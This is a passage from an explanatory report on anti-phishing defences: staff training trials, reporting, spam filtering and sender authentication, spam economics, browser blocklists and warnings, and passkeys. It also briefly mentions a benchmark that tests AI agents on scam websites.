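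However, the hospital chose at random who would be offered interactive lessons, and employees decided whether to finish them. Employees completed only 16% of the generic interactive sessions and 24% of the contextual ones. Someone who answers every question when they could close the page is probably more conscientious than average, and may also read email more carefully.

Ho and colleagues reply that if diligence were the whole explanation, people who finished the static lessons should also have done better. Instead, each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. This is some evidence that the interactive lessons taught people something. But finishing a static lesson took only a click on a button at the bottom of the page, so it was a weaker sign of diligence than answering a series of questions. The static result also has a selection problem, because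 only people who keep failing can complete several lessons.

A stronger test would require everyone to do the interactive exercises. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a test close to this at an American financial technology company. About 6,000 employees completed a course of videos and a quiz, and another 6,000 completed the same course plus interactive exercises in spotting phishing. Each employee then received one fake phishing email within three months. The click rate was 10.6% without the exercises and 10.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike the hospital's exercises, which came straight after a mistake, these came before the test. Still, the result makes it more likely that selection explains much of the 19%.

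The same trial is weaker evidence on whether training is better than none. Its control group had only 462 people, because the company needed most employees to take the course for compliance reasons. The control group clicked 9.8% of the time, slightly less than the trained employees, but the margin of error on the difference is nearly three percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the hospital's.

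### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Companies that sell training report much larger benefits. Campus Technology's *Training Cuts Phishing Success* (2018) gives figures from KnowBe4, which also supplied the hospital's annual course. About 27% of staff in education were likely to fall for a phishing test before training. After a year of it, the same people were 88% less likely to, which would bring the failure rate down to about 3%. These figures compare people with their own earlier results, not with similar people who went untrained over the same period.

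An employer who began with the hospital's vacation policy lure and ended with its login account lure would see failures drop from 30.8% to 1.9%, a 94% improvement, even if nobody had learned anything.

In the Washington trial, the click rate also fell, from 60% on the first email to 32% on the second. Employees who had seen only the notice did about as well as those who had seen a lesson, so the drop is not good evidence that the lessons worked. Caputo and colleagues thought the first email was harder to spot because it seemed to come from inside the organization.

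Results can also improve because staff learn to recognize the employer's tests, or because the people who click most leave their jobs. Comparing trained staff with a control group that receives the same emails in the same months accounts for all of these effects.

### How long the effect lasts

People score higher on security quizzes after training, but in studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed, the improvement had disappeared after four to five months, and in one study after one month. Luo's *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me* puts the usual duration at one to six months. If a lesson works for one to five months, an annual course protects people for less than half the year.

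The later trial by Lain and colleagues suggests that alertness fades rather than knowledge. This could explain why the trials had different results. Lain and colleagues found an improvement when test emails were a few weeks apart, and the hospital found a small one with monthly tests. The 15-month trial, with about two months between emails, found no improvement, and Caputo and colleagues found none with even longer gaps. But the trials also differed in their lessons, employees and control groups, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

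If alertness is what matters, employers need to keep renewing it. But almost all the employees interviewed in the Washington trial said that warnings more often than once a month would be too much and that people would start ignoring them. This kind of training doesn't end the learning lag, because the protection wears off without regular reminders.

### The stronger case for reporting

Employees can protect one another by reporting suspicious messages, even if many still click on phishing links. Once one person reports an attack, the IT department can block the sender and remove the email from other inboxes. Reporting takes much less skill than avoiding clicks.

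Suppose a phishing email reaches 100 employees who act independently. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

**1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%**

Now suppose that training has cut the click rate to 1%, far below the average in any of these trials. The chance that nobody clicks is still only

**0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%**

Employees also have to report phishing quickly. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious email. About 10% of the reports of simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that an attack on 100 employees would produce 8 to 25 reports, very likely including one in the first five minutes. In the last five months of the trial, employees' reports also led to the discovery of 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails.

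Handling the reports was manageable extra work. About 68% of them were correct, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. Software sorted most of them, so staff had to examine only about one and a half emails a day, even though some 21,000 employees could send reports. People kept reporting throughout the 15 months.

At the financial technology company, though, Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click in 36–55% of the combinations of fake email and training group. Neither form of training significantly increased reporting or improved its timing relative to clicks.

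In the Swiss trial, promising employees a box of chocolates to encourage reporting made no difference, and several said that reporting was part of their job. In the 15-month trial, people who were told that a report was correct went on to report more than those who weren't. But the group without confirmation included some people who had reported only harmless emails, so part of the difference may reflect who was in each group.

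The wording of a lesson may matter too. Hydari and colleagues found that the extra clicking after a failed test largely disappeared when the lesson page urged people to report suspicious emails, but increased slightly when the page marked the clues in the email. There were only 17 pages, each paired with a different lure, so it is hard to be sure that the pages caused the difference.

### From employees to the public

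Banks and consumer agencies also teach the public about fraud, but the workplace results don't apply directly to those lessons. The trials mostly measured whether people clicked a link or entered a password within minutes, whereas the victim of an investment scam may make many decisions over several weeks. A lesson that fails to stop hurried clicks could still help someone who has days to think before sending money. Its effect could also fade long before a scammer calls.

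Among employees, age is a poor guide to who needs the training. In the 15-month trial, those aged 18 and 19 were the most likely to fall for the fake emails. Those aged 60 and over did about as well as people in their twenties, and better than those in their fifties. The result may not hold for retired people, who also have no employer to send them reminders.

Lessons from workplace training fade, and those from short campaigns such as the FTC's twelve-day "Never Ever" may fade too. The campaign's simple rules may be easier to remember than a list of clues, but a fair test would have to check whether people still followed them months later. Members of the public also have no IT department to act on their reports. The closest equivalent is the report button in their email account, since large email providers use those reports to train their filters.

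## How email filtering and sender authentication work

When someone reports an email as spam, the provider can use that report to judge later messages from the same sender. Providers combine these reports with several other kinds of evidence, most of which they check before the recipient sees the message. This protection can improve quickly because a provider can update its filter for all its users at once.

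### Checks on the connection

Suppose a criminal uses a network of hijacked home computers (a botnet) to send a million people an email that seems to come from their bank. When one of these computers connects to a recipient's mail server, the server can look up the computer's IP address on a blocklist, a shared list of known bad senders. If the address is there, the server can refuse the message without examining its text.

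In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues observed blocklisting from inside a botnet called Storm. They ran some of the machines that passed on the operators' instructions, and 40,864 hijacked computers sent them delivery reports. About 81% of these computers appeared on a single blocklist. Most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest appeared within an hour and a half. The list was less reliable than this sounds, because a typical computer dropped off it and returned about five times.

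Servers can make other quick checks at this stage, such as refusing mail for addresses that don't exist. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examines a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. In the autumn of 2008, the provider's early checks removed between 32% and 56% of spam before it reached the slower content filter.

### Sender authentication

The server can then check whether the message comes from the domain it names. Email's original design has no such check, so anyone can put a bank's address in the "From" line. Three standards fill the gap:

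- SPF (Sender Policy Framework), in the version by Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the computers that may send mail in its name. The receiving server checks whether the computer that connected is on the list.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature that only someone with the domain's secret key can produce. The receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the domain publishes, which also reveals whether anyone has altered the signed parts of the message.
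- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner can also tell receiving servers how to treat messages that fail, and ask for reports about them.

DMARC is needed because SPF and DKIM don't directly check the "From" domain, as IETF's *DMARCbis* (2024) explains. A criminal could pass SPF with their own domain and still show the reader a bank's address, a mismatch that DMARC catches. But under the current standard, IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (2026), the domain owner only states a preference for how to handle messages that fail, and the receiving provider decides what to do.

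Authentication shows which domain sent a message but not whether the sender is honest, so a criminal who registers a domain resembling the bank's can pass all three checks. The standards make it harder to forge the bank's exact domain, but people still have to spot lookalikes by checking web addresses, which Herley thought wasn't worth most users' time.

### Reputation, content and user reports

A sender's reputation is the provider's record of earlier mail from the same domain or internet address, including how often recipients reported it. Authentication makes this record more useful, because a criminal can't easily exploit the good reputation of a domain they don't control. A newly registered domain has no record, so a provider may accept only a little of its mail at first.

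The content filter then scores the message itself, and depending on the score, the provider puts the message in the inbox or the spam folder, or rejects it. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) describes a filter that used individual words, about 35 suspicious phrases and 20 other clues. The other clues included the time of day, since most junk mail arrived at night, and the proportion of symbols such as dollar signs in the subject line.

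Users can correct a filter's decisions. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) proposed giving everyone two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that each deletion would give the filter another example. The filter could then keep up with spammers' tricks. If spammers misspell a word to avoid detection, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original word, because honest people rarely write it.

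Graham wanted a separate filter for each user, but large providers also pool their users' reports.

### A word filter worked through

Many early content filters used Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a message is spam once the filter has seen its words:

**P(spam | words) = P(words | spam) × P(spam) ÷ P(words)**

P(words | spam) is the probability of seeing those words in a spam message. No one has enough email to estimate it for every combination of words, so Sahami and colleagues assumed that words occur independently of one another within spam and within genuine mail. The assumption is false, since "free" and "offer" tend to appear together, but it lets the filter estimate a probability for each word and multiply them.

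Graham's version starts from the share of messages containing a given word that are spam, and treats spam and genuine mail as equally likely beforehand. If the figures for two words are *p* and *q*, then

**P(spam) = pq ÷ [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]**

In Graham's own mail, the figure was 0.97 for "sex" and 0.99 for "sexy". For a message with both words, the formula gives

**(0.97 × 0.99) ÷ (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01) = 0.9603 ÷ 0.9606 ≈ 99.97%**

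Innocent words lower the probability that a message is spam. "Describe" never appeared in Graham's collection of about 4,000 spam messages, so it got a figure of 0.01. Adding it to the message exactly cancels the effect of "sexy" and brings the probability down to 97%.

### The cost of a lost message

Whether 97% is enough to block a message depends on the cost of a false positive, which is a genuine message that the filter treats as spam. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, give the rule. If losing a genuine message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through, the filter should block a message only when

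**P(spam) > λ ÷ (1 + λ)**

Sahami and colleagues set the threshold at 99.9%, which means losing one genuine message is as bad as receiving 999 spam messages. The table applies that value to the two example messages, with the harm from one delivered spam message as the unit.

| Message | Probability of spam | Expected cost of blocking | Expected cost of delivering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
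| "Sex" and "sexy" | 99.97% | 0.0003 × 999 ≈ 0.3 | about 1 | Block |
| The same words and "describe" | 97% | 0.03 × 999 ≈ 30 | 0.97 | Deliver |

Such a high threshold makes sense if the filter deletes what it blocks. A mistake does less harm if the user can recover the message from a spam folder. Setting λ = 9 lowers the threshold to 90%, which Graham also used, and the filter should then block both messages. But Graham pointed out that people stop looking in the spam folder once a filter becomes very good, so its rare mistakes do more harm.

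Early tests showed how hard it was to avoid blocking genuine mail. The best filter built by Sahami and colleagues caught 98.3% of the junk in one test without blocking any genuine mail. In another test, where only about a fifth of the messages were junk, it caught 80%, and about one in 13 of the messages it blocked was genuine. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested a filter that looked only at words on 2,893 messages. When it blocked only messages it rated more than 99.9% likely to be spam, it did better than no filter at just one setting for the number of words it checked, and at that setting it caught less than two thirds of the spam. They concluded that it wasn't safe to let such a filter delete mail.

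### How little a spammer earns

Kanich and colleagues also measured what spam earned by changing the links in some of Storm's messages to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites, including an online pharmacy. Herley's figure of $2,731 in sales comes from the pharmacy campaign.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347.6 million | 100% |
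| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The campaign made one sale for every 12.4 million messages, or about $7.86 in sales per million. A spammer who worked on commission would have kept roughly half, or $3.93. Sending a million messages through someone else's botnet cost nearly $80 at the time, about 20 times that commission. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were probably selling the drugs themselves and so paid only to maintain the botnet.

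With margins this thin, a modest drop in delivery can make a campaign unprofitable. Suppose a spammer earns $3.93 per million messages and spends an illustrative $3 to send them. If better filters reduce the number delivered by a quarter, earnings fall to $2.95 and the campaign loses money, which gives the spammer a reason to stop.

Spammers can also respond by sending more email, as they did with earlier filters, according to Kanich and colleagues. Their sales figures come from 28 purchases in one 26-day campaign, and they warned other researchers against applying the rates elsewhere. They roughly estimated that the whole botnet could have sold about $3.5 million worth of drugs a year, so a tiny response rate could still support a business.

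### The McColo shutdown

Disconnecting the computers that control botnets can stop spam at its source. McColo, a Californian company that rented out servers, hosted the control systems of six major botnets. Spamhaus reports in *Another one bytes the dust* that it and others had warned about the company for several years. On 11 November 2008, McColo's two internet providers cut it off after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation.

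According to Google (2009), spam fell by 70% but by January had risen 156% from November's level, which would put it at about three quarters of its volume before the shutdown. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dates the full recovery to the second half of March, about four months after the shutdown. eWeek reported that MessageLabs put it in February. Google suspected that spammers had built sturdier botnets, or were sending less than they could to avoid exposing another host.

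Users saw less improvement than the 70% suggests. Clayton found that the British provider's blocklists caught proportionately less spam after the shutdown. Messages to non-existent addresses, which had reached 900,000 on some days, fell to around 50,000. Checks that take little computing power would therefore have stopped much of the spam that disappeared anyway.

### The banks behind the shops

Spammers who advertise products also need a way to take payment. Around 2010, researchers bought drugs, imitation luxury goods, software and herbal products from shops that advertised through spam, and traced the companies involved in each sale. One seller of domain names had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But about 900 other accredited sellers also sold names, often for less than a dollar each, so losing one supplier would have inconvenienced spammers only briefly.

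Only three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods. A new merchant account took days or weeks to open, and few banks would knowingly accept this kind of business. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many shops were still using the same banks or had moved to others in the same small group, but three pharmacy networks, including two of the largest, had moved to a bank outside it.

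The researchers suggested that American card issuers refuse payments to the banks that served these shops. Test purchases could keep the list of banks up to date faster than the shops could open new accounts. In lecture slides, Paxson, one of the *Spamalytics* researchers, later quoted an angry complaint that Visa was cutting off payments and that on some programmes only about half went through. The complaint suggests that payments were a weak point, though it can't show how much spam the pressure prevented. Refusing payments works only against spammers who sell things by card. It doesn't stop phishers who steal passwords, because they don't need a merchant account.

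### How much email is spam

Spam's share of all email rose steeply in the early 2000s and is now well below its level in 2009. Androutsopoulos and colleagues cite the 1997 figure in the table, and the latest figure is from the security company Kaspersky (2026).

| Period | Spam as a share of email | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 10% | A study of one corporate network |
| 2003 | 40% | MessageLabs |
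| 2004 | 73% | MessageLabs |
| Early 2009 | 76% | MessageLabs |
| 2025 | 45% | Kaspersky |

MessageLabs and Kaspersky sell security products, and outsiders can't check their figures. Each company sees a different part of the world's email and decides for itself what counts as spam. A provider that refuses many connections may also leave the blocked messages out of its total.

Spammers may also be sending as much as before, even though spam's share of email has fallen. On these figures, there were about 3.1 spam messages for every genuine one in early 2009 and 0.8 in 2025. If the amount of genuine email has roughly quadrupled since 2009, the volume of spam is about the same.

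How much spam reaches their inboxes matters more to users. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* gives the best-known figure: Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At those rates, up to about 15 million a day could still get through. Outsiders can't check the 99.9% figure either, and Google can count only the missed messages it later identifies.

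If 45% of the mail sent to Gmail were spam and the filter stopped 99.9% of that spam, about one inbox message in 1,200 would be spam. Someone who receives 100 inbox messages a day would still see one about every twelve days.

Independent evidence on how much spam reaches inboxes is older and much narrower. In 2008, Kanich and colleagues had the Storm botnet send its spam to their own test accounts. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through about one in 760. They warned against ranking the services based on one short campaign. They also found many smaller domains with no effective filtering, whose users probably saw far more spam.

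### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

For years, senders could choose whether to authenticate their mail. Google later began requiring some form of authentication, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that this cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 75%. In 2024, Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders, which Google defines as senders of more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses.

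Bulk senders to Gmail must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. Google can slow down mail that breaks the rules, and the error codes listed in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* show which check failed. Gmail began to increase both temporary and permanent rejections in November 2025, according to Lilley (2025) in *Gmail's enforcement ramps up*.

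The rules changed senders' behaviour quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains adopted authentication or DMARC in the first sixty days of 2024. It also cites Google's figures, which show a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. Valimail sells authentication services, and outsiders can't verify Google's counts.

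The 265 billion messages average about 0.7 billion a day over the year, or 5% of the number Google says it blocks daily. Some were probably legitimate newsletters whose senders then fixed their settings. The figures show that senders complied, but they don't establish that less fraud reached inboxes, because spammers can authenticate domains they own. The rules still made impersonation harder without requiring recipients to do anything.

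### What filters don't stop

Graham predicted in 2002 that spammers would give up once filters were good enough, but spam still made up almost half of the world's email in 2025, by Kaspersky's count. He was right that a message would have to look just like the recipient's ordinary mail to get past a filter. He thought this would severely constrain spammers because most of them were selling something.

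A fraudulent request to pay an invoice can look like the requests an accounts clerk gets every day. If the fraudster sends it to only one clerk, the email provider has no other copies to compare it with and no earlier reports to go on. The message can also come from a new domain that passes every authentication check. Filters work best against bulk spam and are weakest against carefully targeted messages, which can cost each victim far more.

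Messages from a hijacked account are even harder to catch. If a criminal gets into a supplier's real mailbox and sends the clerk new bank details, SPF, DKIM and DMARC all pass because the message really comes from the supplier's domain. The supplier's good reputation also makes filters less likely to block the message, and the criminal can reply within an existing conversation. The clerk's best protection is to confirm the change by calling a number already on file.

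Filters also give people less practice, because users who rarely see a crude fake have fewer chances to learn what one looks like.

Scammers can avoid email. Text messages, phone calls, social networks and online marketplaces have their own protections, including registers of text-message senders in some countries, but they don't share a system like DMARC. Companies that run apps with end-to-end encryption can't read and score messages on their servers. A scammer can also send a harmless greeting by email, then move the conversation to one of these apps before mentioning money. An AI agent that reads its user's inbox benefits from the email provider's filters, but one that browses the web or answers marketplace messages will read text that no email filter has checked.

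## Browser warnings, blocklists and logins that resist phishing

When a phishing email gets past the filter and someone clicks on the link, the fake site still has to get a password out of the visitor. The browser can warn the visitor, or the login system can make anything they enter useless to the attacker. Both defences are meant for people who can't tell that the site is fake, and studies since 2006 suggest that this is most people at least some of the time.

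### Why people miss fake sites

Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, showed 22 university students and staff 19 websites and asked which were fake. Seven were real, nine were copies of actual phishing sites, and three were fakes the researchers built using more advanced tricks. The participants knew to look for fakes, which gave them an advantage over people using the web normally. They judged an average of 11.6 sites correctly, compared with the 9.5 expected from guessing.

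The most convincing fake site copied the Bank of the West homepage at the address bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, including a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security, and only one person noticed the double v. Two participants trusted the page because of its animated bear, which one of them thought would take a lot of effort to copy.

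The five participants who looked only at the content of the page, and never at the address bar, got the five lowest scores. But the address could also mislead careful people. About 77% mistook a genuine page of the broker E*Trade for a fake. The page had a plain design for mobile phones, and its address belonged to another company. One man judged 18 of the 19 sites correctly by typing each company's address into a second window and comparing the two sites. He started doing this after a relative fell for a PayPal phishing attack. Few people would take that much trouble every time they log in.

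Nine years later, *Why phishing still works* (Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson, 2015) reported a similar test that also tracked participants' eye movements. The participants knew to look for phishing sites and detected 53% of them, which is also the average detection rate for the twelve fakes in the 2006 study. The exact match is a coincidence, since the sites and the people were different, but the results give no sign that people had become better at spotting fakes.

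### How a browser blocklist works

Browsers compensate for this with blocklists of known phishing pages. Chrome, Firefox and Safari use Google Safe Browsing, and Microsoft's Edge uses SmartScreen. According to *PhishLang* (2024), the two lists cover nearly 95% of internet users by default.

A blocklist operator finds a suspicious page through a user's report or an automated crawler, checks that it is really phishing, and adds its address to the list. According to *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), Chrome and Firefox regularly download a copy of the list. If the user tries to visit an address on it, the browser asks Google's server whether the address is still listed, and if so shows a warning in place of the page.

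Attackers try to delay each stage of blocklisting. Many phishing sites use "cloaking", showing an error message or harmless content to any visitor that looks like a security company's crawler. The link in the email may also lead to an innocent-looking address that forwards the visitor to the phishing page. Even after the blocklist operator lists the page, some browsers will still be using an older copy of the list.

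Finding the pages seems to be a large part of the problem. In the *PhishLang* study, Safe Browsing's detection of one type of evasive page rose from 35% to 73% after researchers reported pages that the blocklists had missed. SmartScreen's detection of another type rose from 18% to 86%. The operators could evidently recognize many of these pages once someone reported them.

Some published delays make blocklists look slower than they are because they include time before the attack begins, when nobody is in danger. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median of 16.3 days between the registration of a domain for phishing and its appearance on a blocklist, but a criminal can register a domain weeks before using it.

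### The life of a phishing campaign

A better measure starts with the first victim. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this way, using records from a major financial company that phishers often impersonated. Many fake pages load logos and other files from the real company's servers, so the company's records show when people visited the fakes. The researchers analysed a year of these records, starting in October 2018, and matched visitors to accounts that criminals later broke into or used for fraud.

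| Average time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before detection | First visit to the page, probably the attacker testing it |
| 8 h 44 min before | First victim arrives |
| Detection | The page appears in a feed of known phishing addresses |
| 1 hour after | Browser warnings have cut the attack's effectiveness to 72% of its earlier level |
| 2 hours after | 44% |
| 7 hours after | Under 10% |
| 12 h 26 min after | Last victim arrives |

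The average phishing campaign lasted about 21 hours from first victim to last. 
Of the victims, 63% had visited the page before anyone detected it, so even a warning shown in every browser from the moment of detection would have come too late for them.

Individual attacks varied widely around these averages. The biggest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, and one campaign lasted 259 days. The records covered only about 39% of the known phishing hosts that imitated the company, because the others didn't load anything from its servers.

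Companies can also use the same records to protect customers after they have made a mistake. Of the visitors the company could identify, at least 7.4% later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days after visiting the fake page. A company that spots the visit can often secure the account before the thief uses it. The researchers helped protect tens of thousands of accounts this way.

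### Does Safe Browsing catch one site in five?

A more recent study, *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), seems to show that blocklists miss most phishing sites. The researchers took 286,237 phishing addresses from an industry feed and checked every half hour whether the pages were still online. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on rebuilt scam websites, cites the study for the claim that Safe Browsing flags fewer than one phishing site in five and takes an average of 4.5 days to do so.

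Lee and colleagues found that Safe Browsing listed only 18.4% of the addresses, with an average delay of 4.5 days. But half of the listings came within 5.8 hours, and a minority of very late ones pulled up the average. The sites' lifetimes were also uneven, with an average of 54 hours and a median of 5.5 hours. Lee and colleagues also report that 84% of sites had gone offline before Safe Browsing detected them. They seem to have used the 4.5-day average as the cut-off, in which case the figure doesn't mean that 84% of the listings came too late.

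The 18.4% is a share of addresses, and the share of victims protected could be quite different. Safe Browsing tended to catch sites that stayed up longer, which may have had more visitors, but Oest and colleagues found that the largest attacks were good at evading detection. Lee and colleagues used the downloadable version of the list. Since 2024, Chrome has also checked addresses against a live list on Google's servers, so its users may be better protected than the study suggests. Safe Browsing still did much better than the seven other blocklists, the best of which listed about 6% of the addresses.

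One explanation Lee and colleagues give for long-lived sites, that changing appearance helps them evade detection, is doubtful. Sites that changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with 1.9 hours for those that changed once. But the researchers checked each site only once every half hour, so a site had to survive for at least 50 hours before they could record 100 changes. Long-lived sites would therefore show many changes even if changing did nothing to help them survive.

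### Warnings that interrupt

A blocklisted page is harmless only if the user heeds the warning. For *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong recruited 60 people for what they described as a study of online shopping. The participants used their own credit cards to buy cheap items, such as a box of paper clips, from Amazon and eBay. After each purchase, the researchers sent them a phishing email that seemed to come from the shop and threatened to cancel the order.

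| Warning | Participants | Entered information on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, small box beside the page | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, full-page warning | 20 | 9 |
| Firefox, warning over a dimmed page | 20 | 0 |

The small box worked no better than having no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user had already started typing, the next keystroke closed it. Six of the ten people in that group never noticed it. The two warnings that interrupted people worked much better, although many Internet Explorer users ignored theirs because it looked like the browser's warnings about less serious problems. Participants used the browser they had at home, so some of the difference between Firefox and Internet Explorer may come from differences between their users.

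The warnings protected people who had learned nothing about the trick. About a third of those who left the fake sites still thought the emails were genuine and that they would lose their orders. Two participants closed the warning without reading it, went back to the email and clicked the link again, four or five times in all. They decided the website was broken and gave up, which kept their passwords safe.

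People heeded browser warnings more often in everyday use than laboratory studies had suggested. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed in May and June 2013 to users who had agreed to share data. Users clicked through 9% of Firefox's phishing warnings and 18% of Chrome's. Among Firefox users on Linux, who tend to be more technically skilled, the rate was 35%. Linux gives no extra protection against phishing, so these users may have been too confident in their own judgement.

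People were much more likely to ignore certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right site. They clicked through 33% of these in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. False alarms are probably part of the reason people ignored these warnings more often than Safe Browsing warnings. Safe Browsing almost never lists a page by mistake, but a legitimate website that is badly configured can trigger a certificate warning every day, and its visitors learn to click past it.

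### A redesign that taught nobody

Google then tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, removed the technical terms, cut the text to a sentence and gave examples of what an attacker might steal. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue until users clicked "Advanced".

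The new wording hardly helped people understand the danger. In one survey question, respondents saw a warning and chose which of two things might happen if they ignored it while checking their email. With the new text, 49% chose correctly, up from 38% with the old text but no better than guessing. When asked which information was at risk, most people chose "all of the above", whichever browser's text they had seen.

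The team also tried the wording and the layout separately on users of Chrome's test versions.

| Text | Layout | Users who turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 31% |
| New | Old | 32% |
| New | New | 58% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the layout. When Google released the new warning to all Chrome users in August 2014, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, whereas the benefit of staff training often fades within months. The researchers worried that some users might not find the hidden link and would think they couldn't continue, which is a problem when the warning is a false alarm.

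### Logins tied to the true domain

All of these warnings depend on someone finding the fake page first. Some logins protect people even from a page that went online a minute ago, because each login's secret is tied to one domain and software checks that domain.

A password manager is the simplest example. It saves each password with the domain where the user created it, and later offers the password only if the domain in the address bar matches. At bankofthevvest.com it would offer nothing, because the two v's don't match the w in the saved domain. Unlike checking addresses by eye, this takes the user no time. But a user who assumes the password manager is broken can still copy the password out of it and paste it into the fake site.

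Security keys and passkeys remove this possibility, because there is no password to copy. A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or communicates with a phone. A passkey uses the same method, but the secret is stored on the user's phone or computer, or in a password manager, and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The login works like this:

1. When the user registers with a bank, the device creates two linked keys for the bank's domain. The bank stores the public key, and the private key stays with the user.
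2. At each login, the bank's server sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser tells the device which domain the page comes from, and the device looks for a private key made for that domain.
4. Once the user approves, the device uses the private key to sign a response that covers both the challenge and the domain.
5. The bank uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge and the domain are the right ones.

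A look-alike site fails at the third step. It can pass on a real challenge from the bank, but the browser reports the page's real domain, and the device has no key for that domain. If a faulty device signed anyway, the response would contain the wrong domain and the bank would reject it. The attacker can't reuse an old response either, because the challenge changes every time. Even a user who is completely fooled has nothing to type into the fake site or read out over the phone.

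### Why one-time codes are weaker

A one-time code, sent by text message or generated by an app, isn't tied to the domain in this way. When a victim types a password into a fake bank site, the attacker's software immediately enters it on the real one. The bank texts the victim a code, the victim types that into the fake site too, and the software uses it to log in before it expires. Oest and colleagues noted that some ready-made phishing kits could already do this in real time.

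Codes still stop attackers who have only a stolen password. In May 2019, Google published a year-long study of attempts to break into its users' accounts, which measured how many attacks each kind of extra check blocked.

| Extra check | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
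| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 96% figure for text messages reflects a time when most bulk phishers didn't bother to relay codes, because plenty of accounts had no extra check. That figure should fall as kits that relay codes become cheaper. The figure for security keys doesn't depend on the attacker's effort in the same way. People who used only security keys were probably more careful than average, but the way the keys work gives good reason to believe the result.

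### How many people use passkeys

Security keys never became common among the public, partly because people have to buy them and carry them. Apple, Google and Microsoft announced in 2022 that they would build passkeys into their phones, computers and browsers. In a 2025 survey of consumers in five countries for the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standard, 69% said they had turned on a passkey for at least one account. Nearly half of the 100 most popular websites offered passkeys.

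Turning on a passkey for one account doesn't protect a person's other accounts. The Alliance also collected figures from several large companies that had promoted passkeys early, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By October 2025, about a third of their accounts had a passkey, and passkeys made up about a quarter of logins. The share is probably lower at companies that have promoted them less. Few people probably understand how a passkey defeats a fake site, but they don't need to, because they only have to accept when their phone offers to create one.

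### Fallback logins and account recovery

A passkey protects an account fully only if the service accepts no weaker way to log in. Most services still accept a password, for people on someone else's computer or an old browser. A fake site can display a message that passkeys aren't working today and ask for the password and a texted code. The attacker can then log in with those two, without compromising the passkey.

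Account recovery causes a similar problem. People lose their phones, and services need a way to let them back in. In Google's 2019 research, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when asked to confirm a login, and 34% couldn't remember their secondary email address. If the service emails a recovery link, anyone who has broken into the inbox can use it. If it sends a text message instead, a criminal can try to persuade the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. At a company, a criminal can call the help desk and pretend to be an employee with a new phone. Many people also keep all their passkeys in one Apple or Google account, so that account's recovery process affects the security of all those logins.

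Services can make these routes safer, for example by asking users to register a backup device, or by waiting a few days and notifying every known device before resetting a login. The delay annoys honest users who are locked out, which is one reason services are reluctant to add it. Removing the password is also risky until nearly everyone has a second way to log in.

Domain-bound logins are also limited because they protect accounts but not payments. A fake shop doesn't need a customer's bank password if the customer is willing to pay, and the customer can use a passkey to log in to the real bank and make the transfer. This limit also matters for AI agents, which Wu and colleagues found were more likely to make payments on scam sites than to give away credentials.

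## Payment checks, reimbursement rules and scam losses

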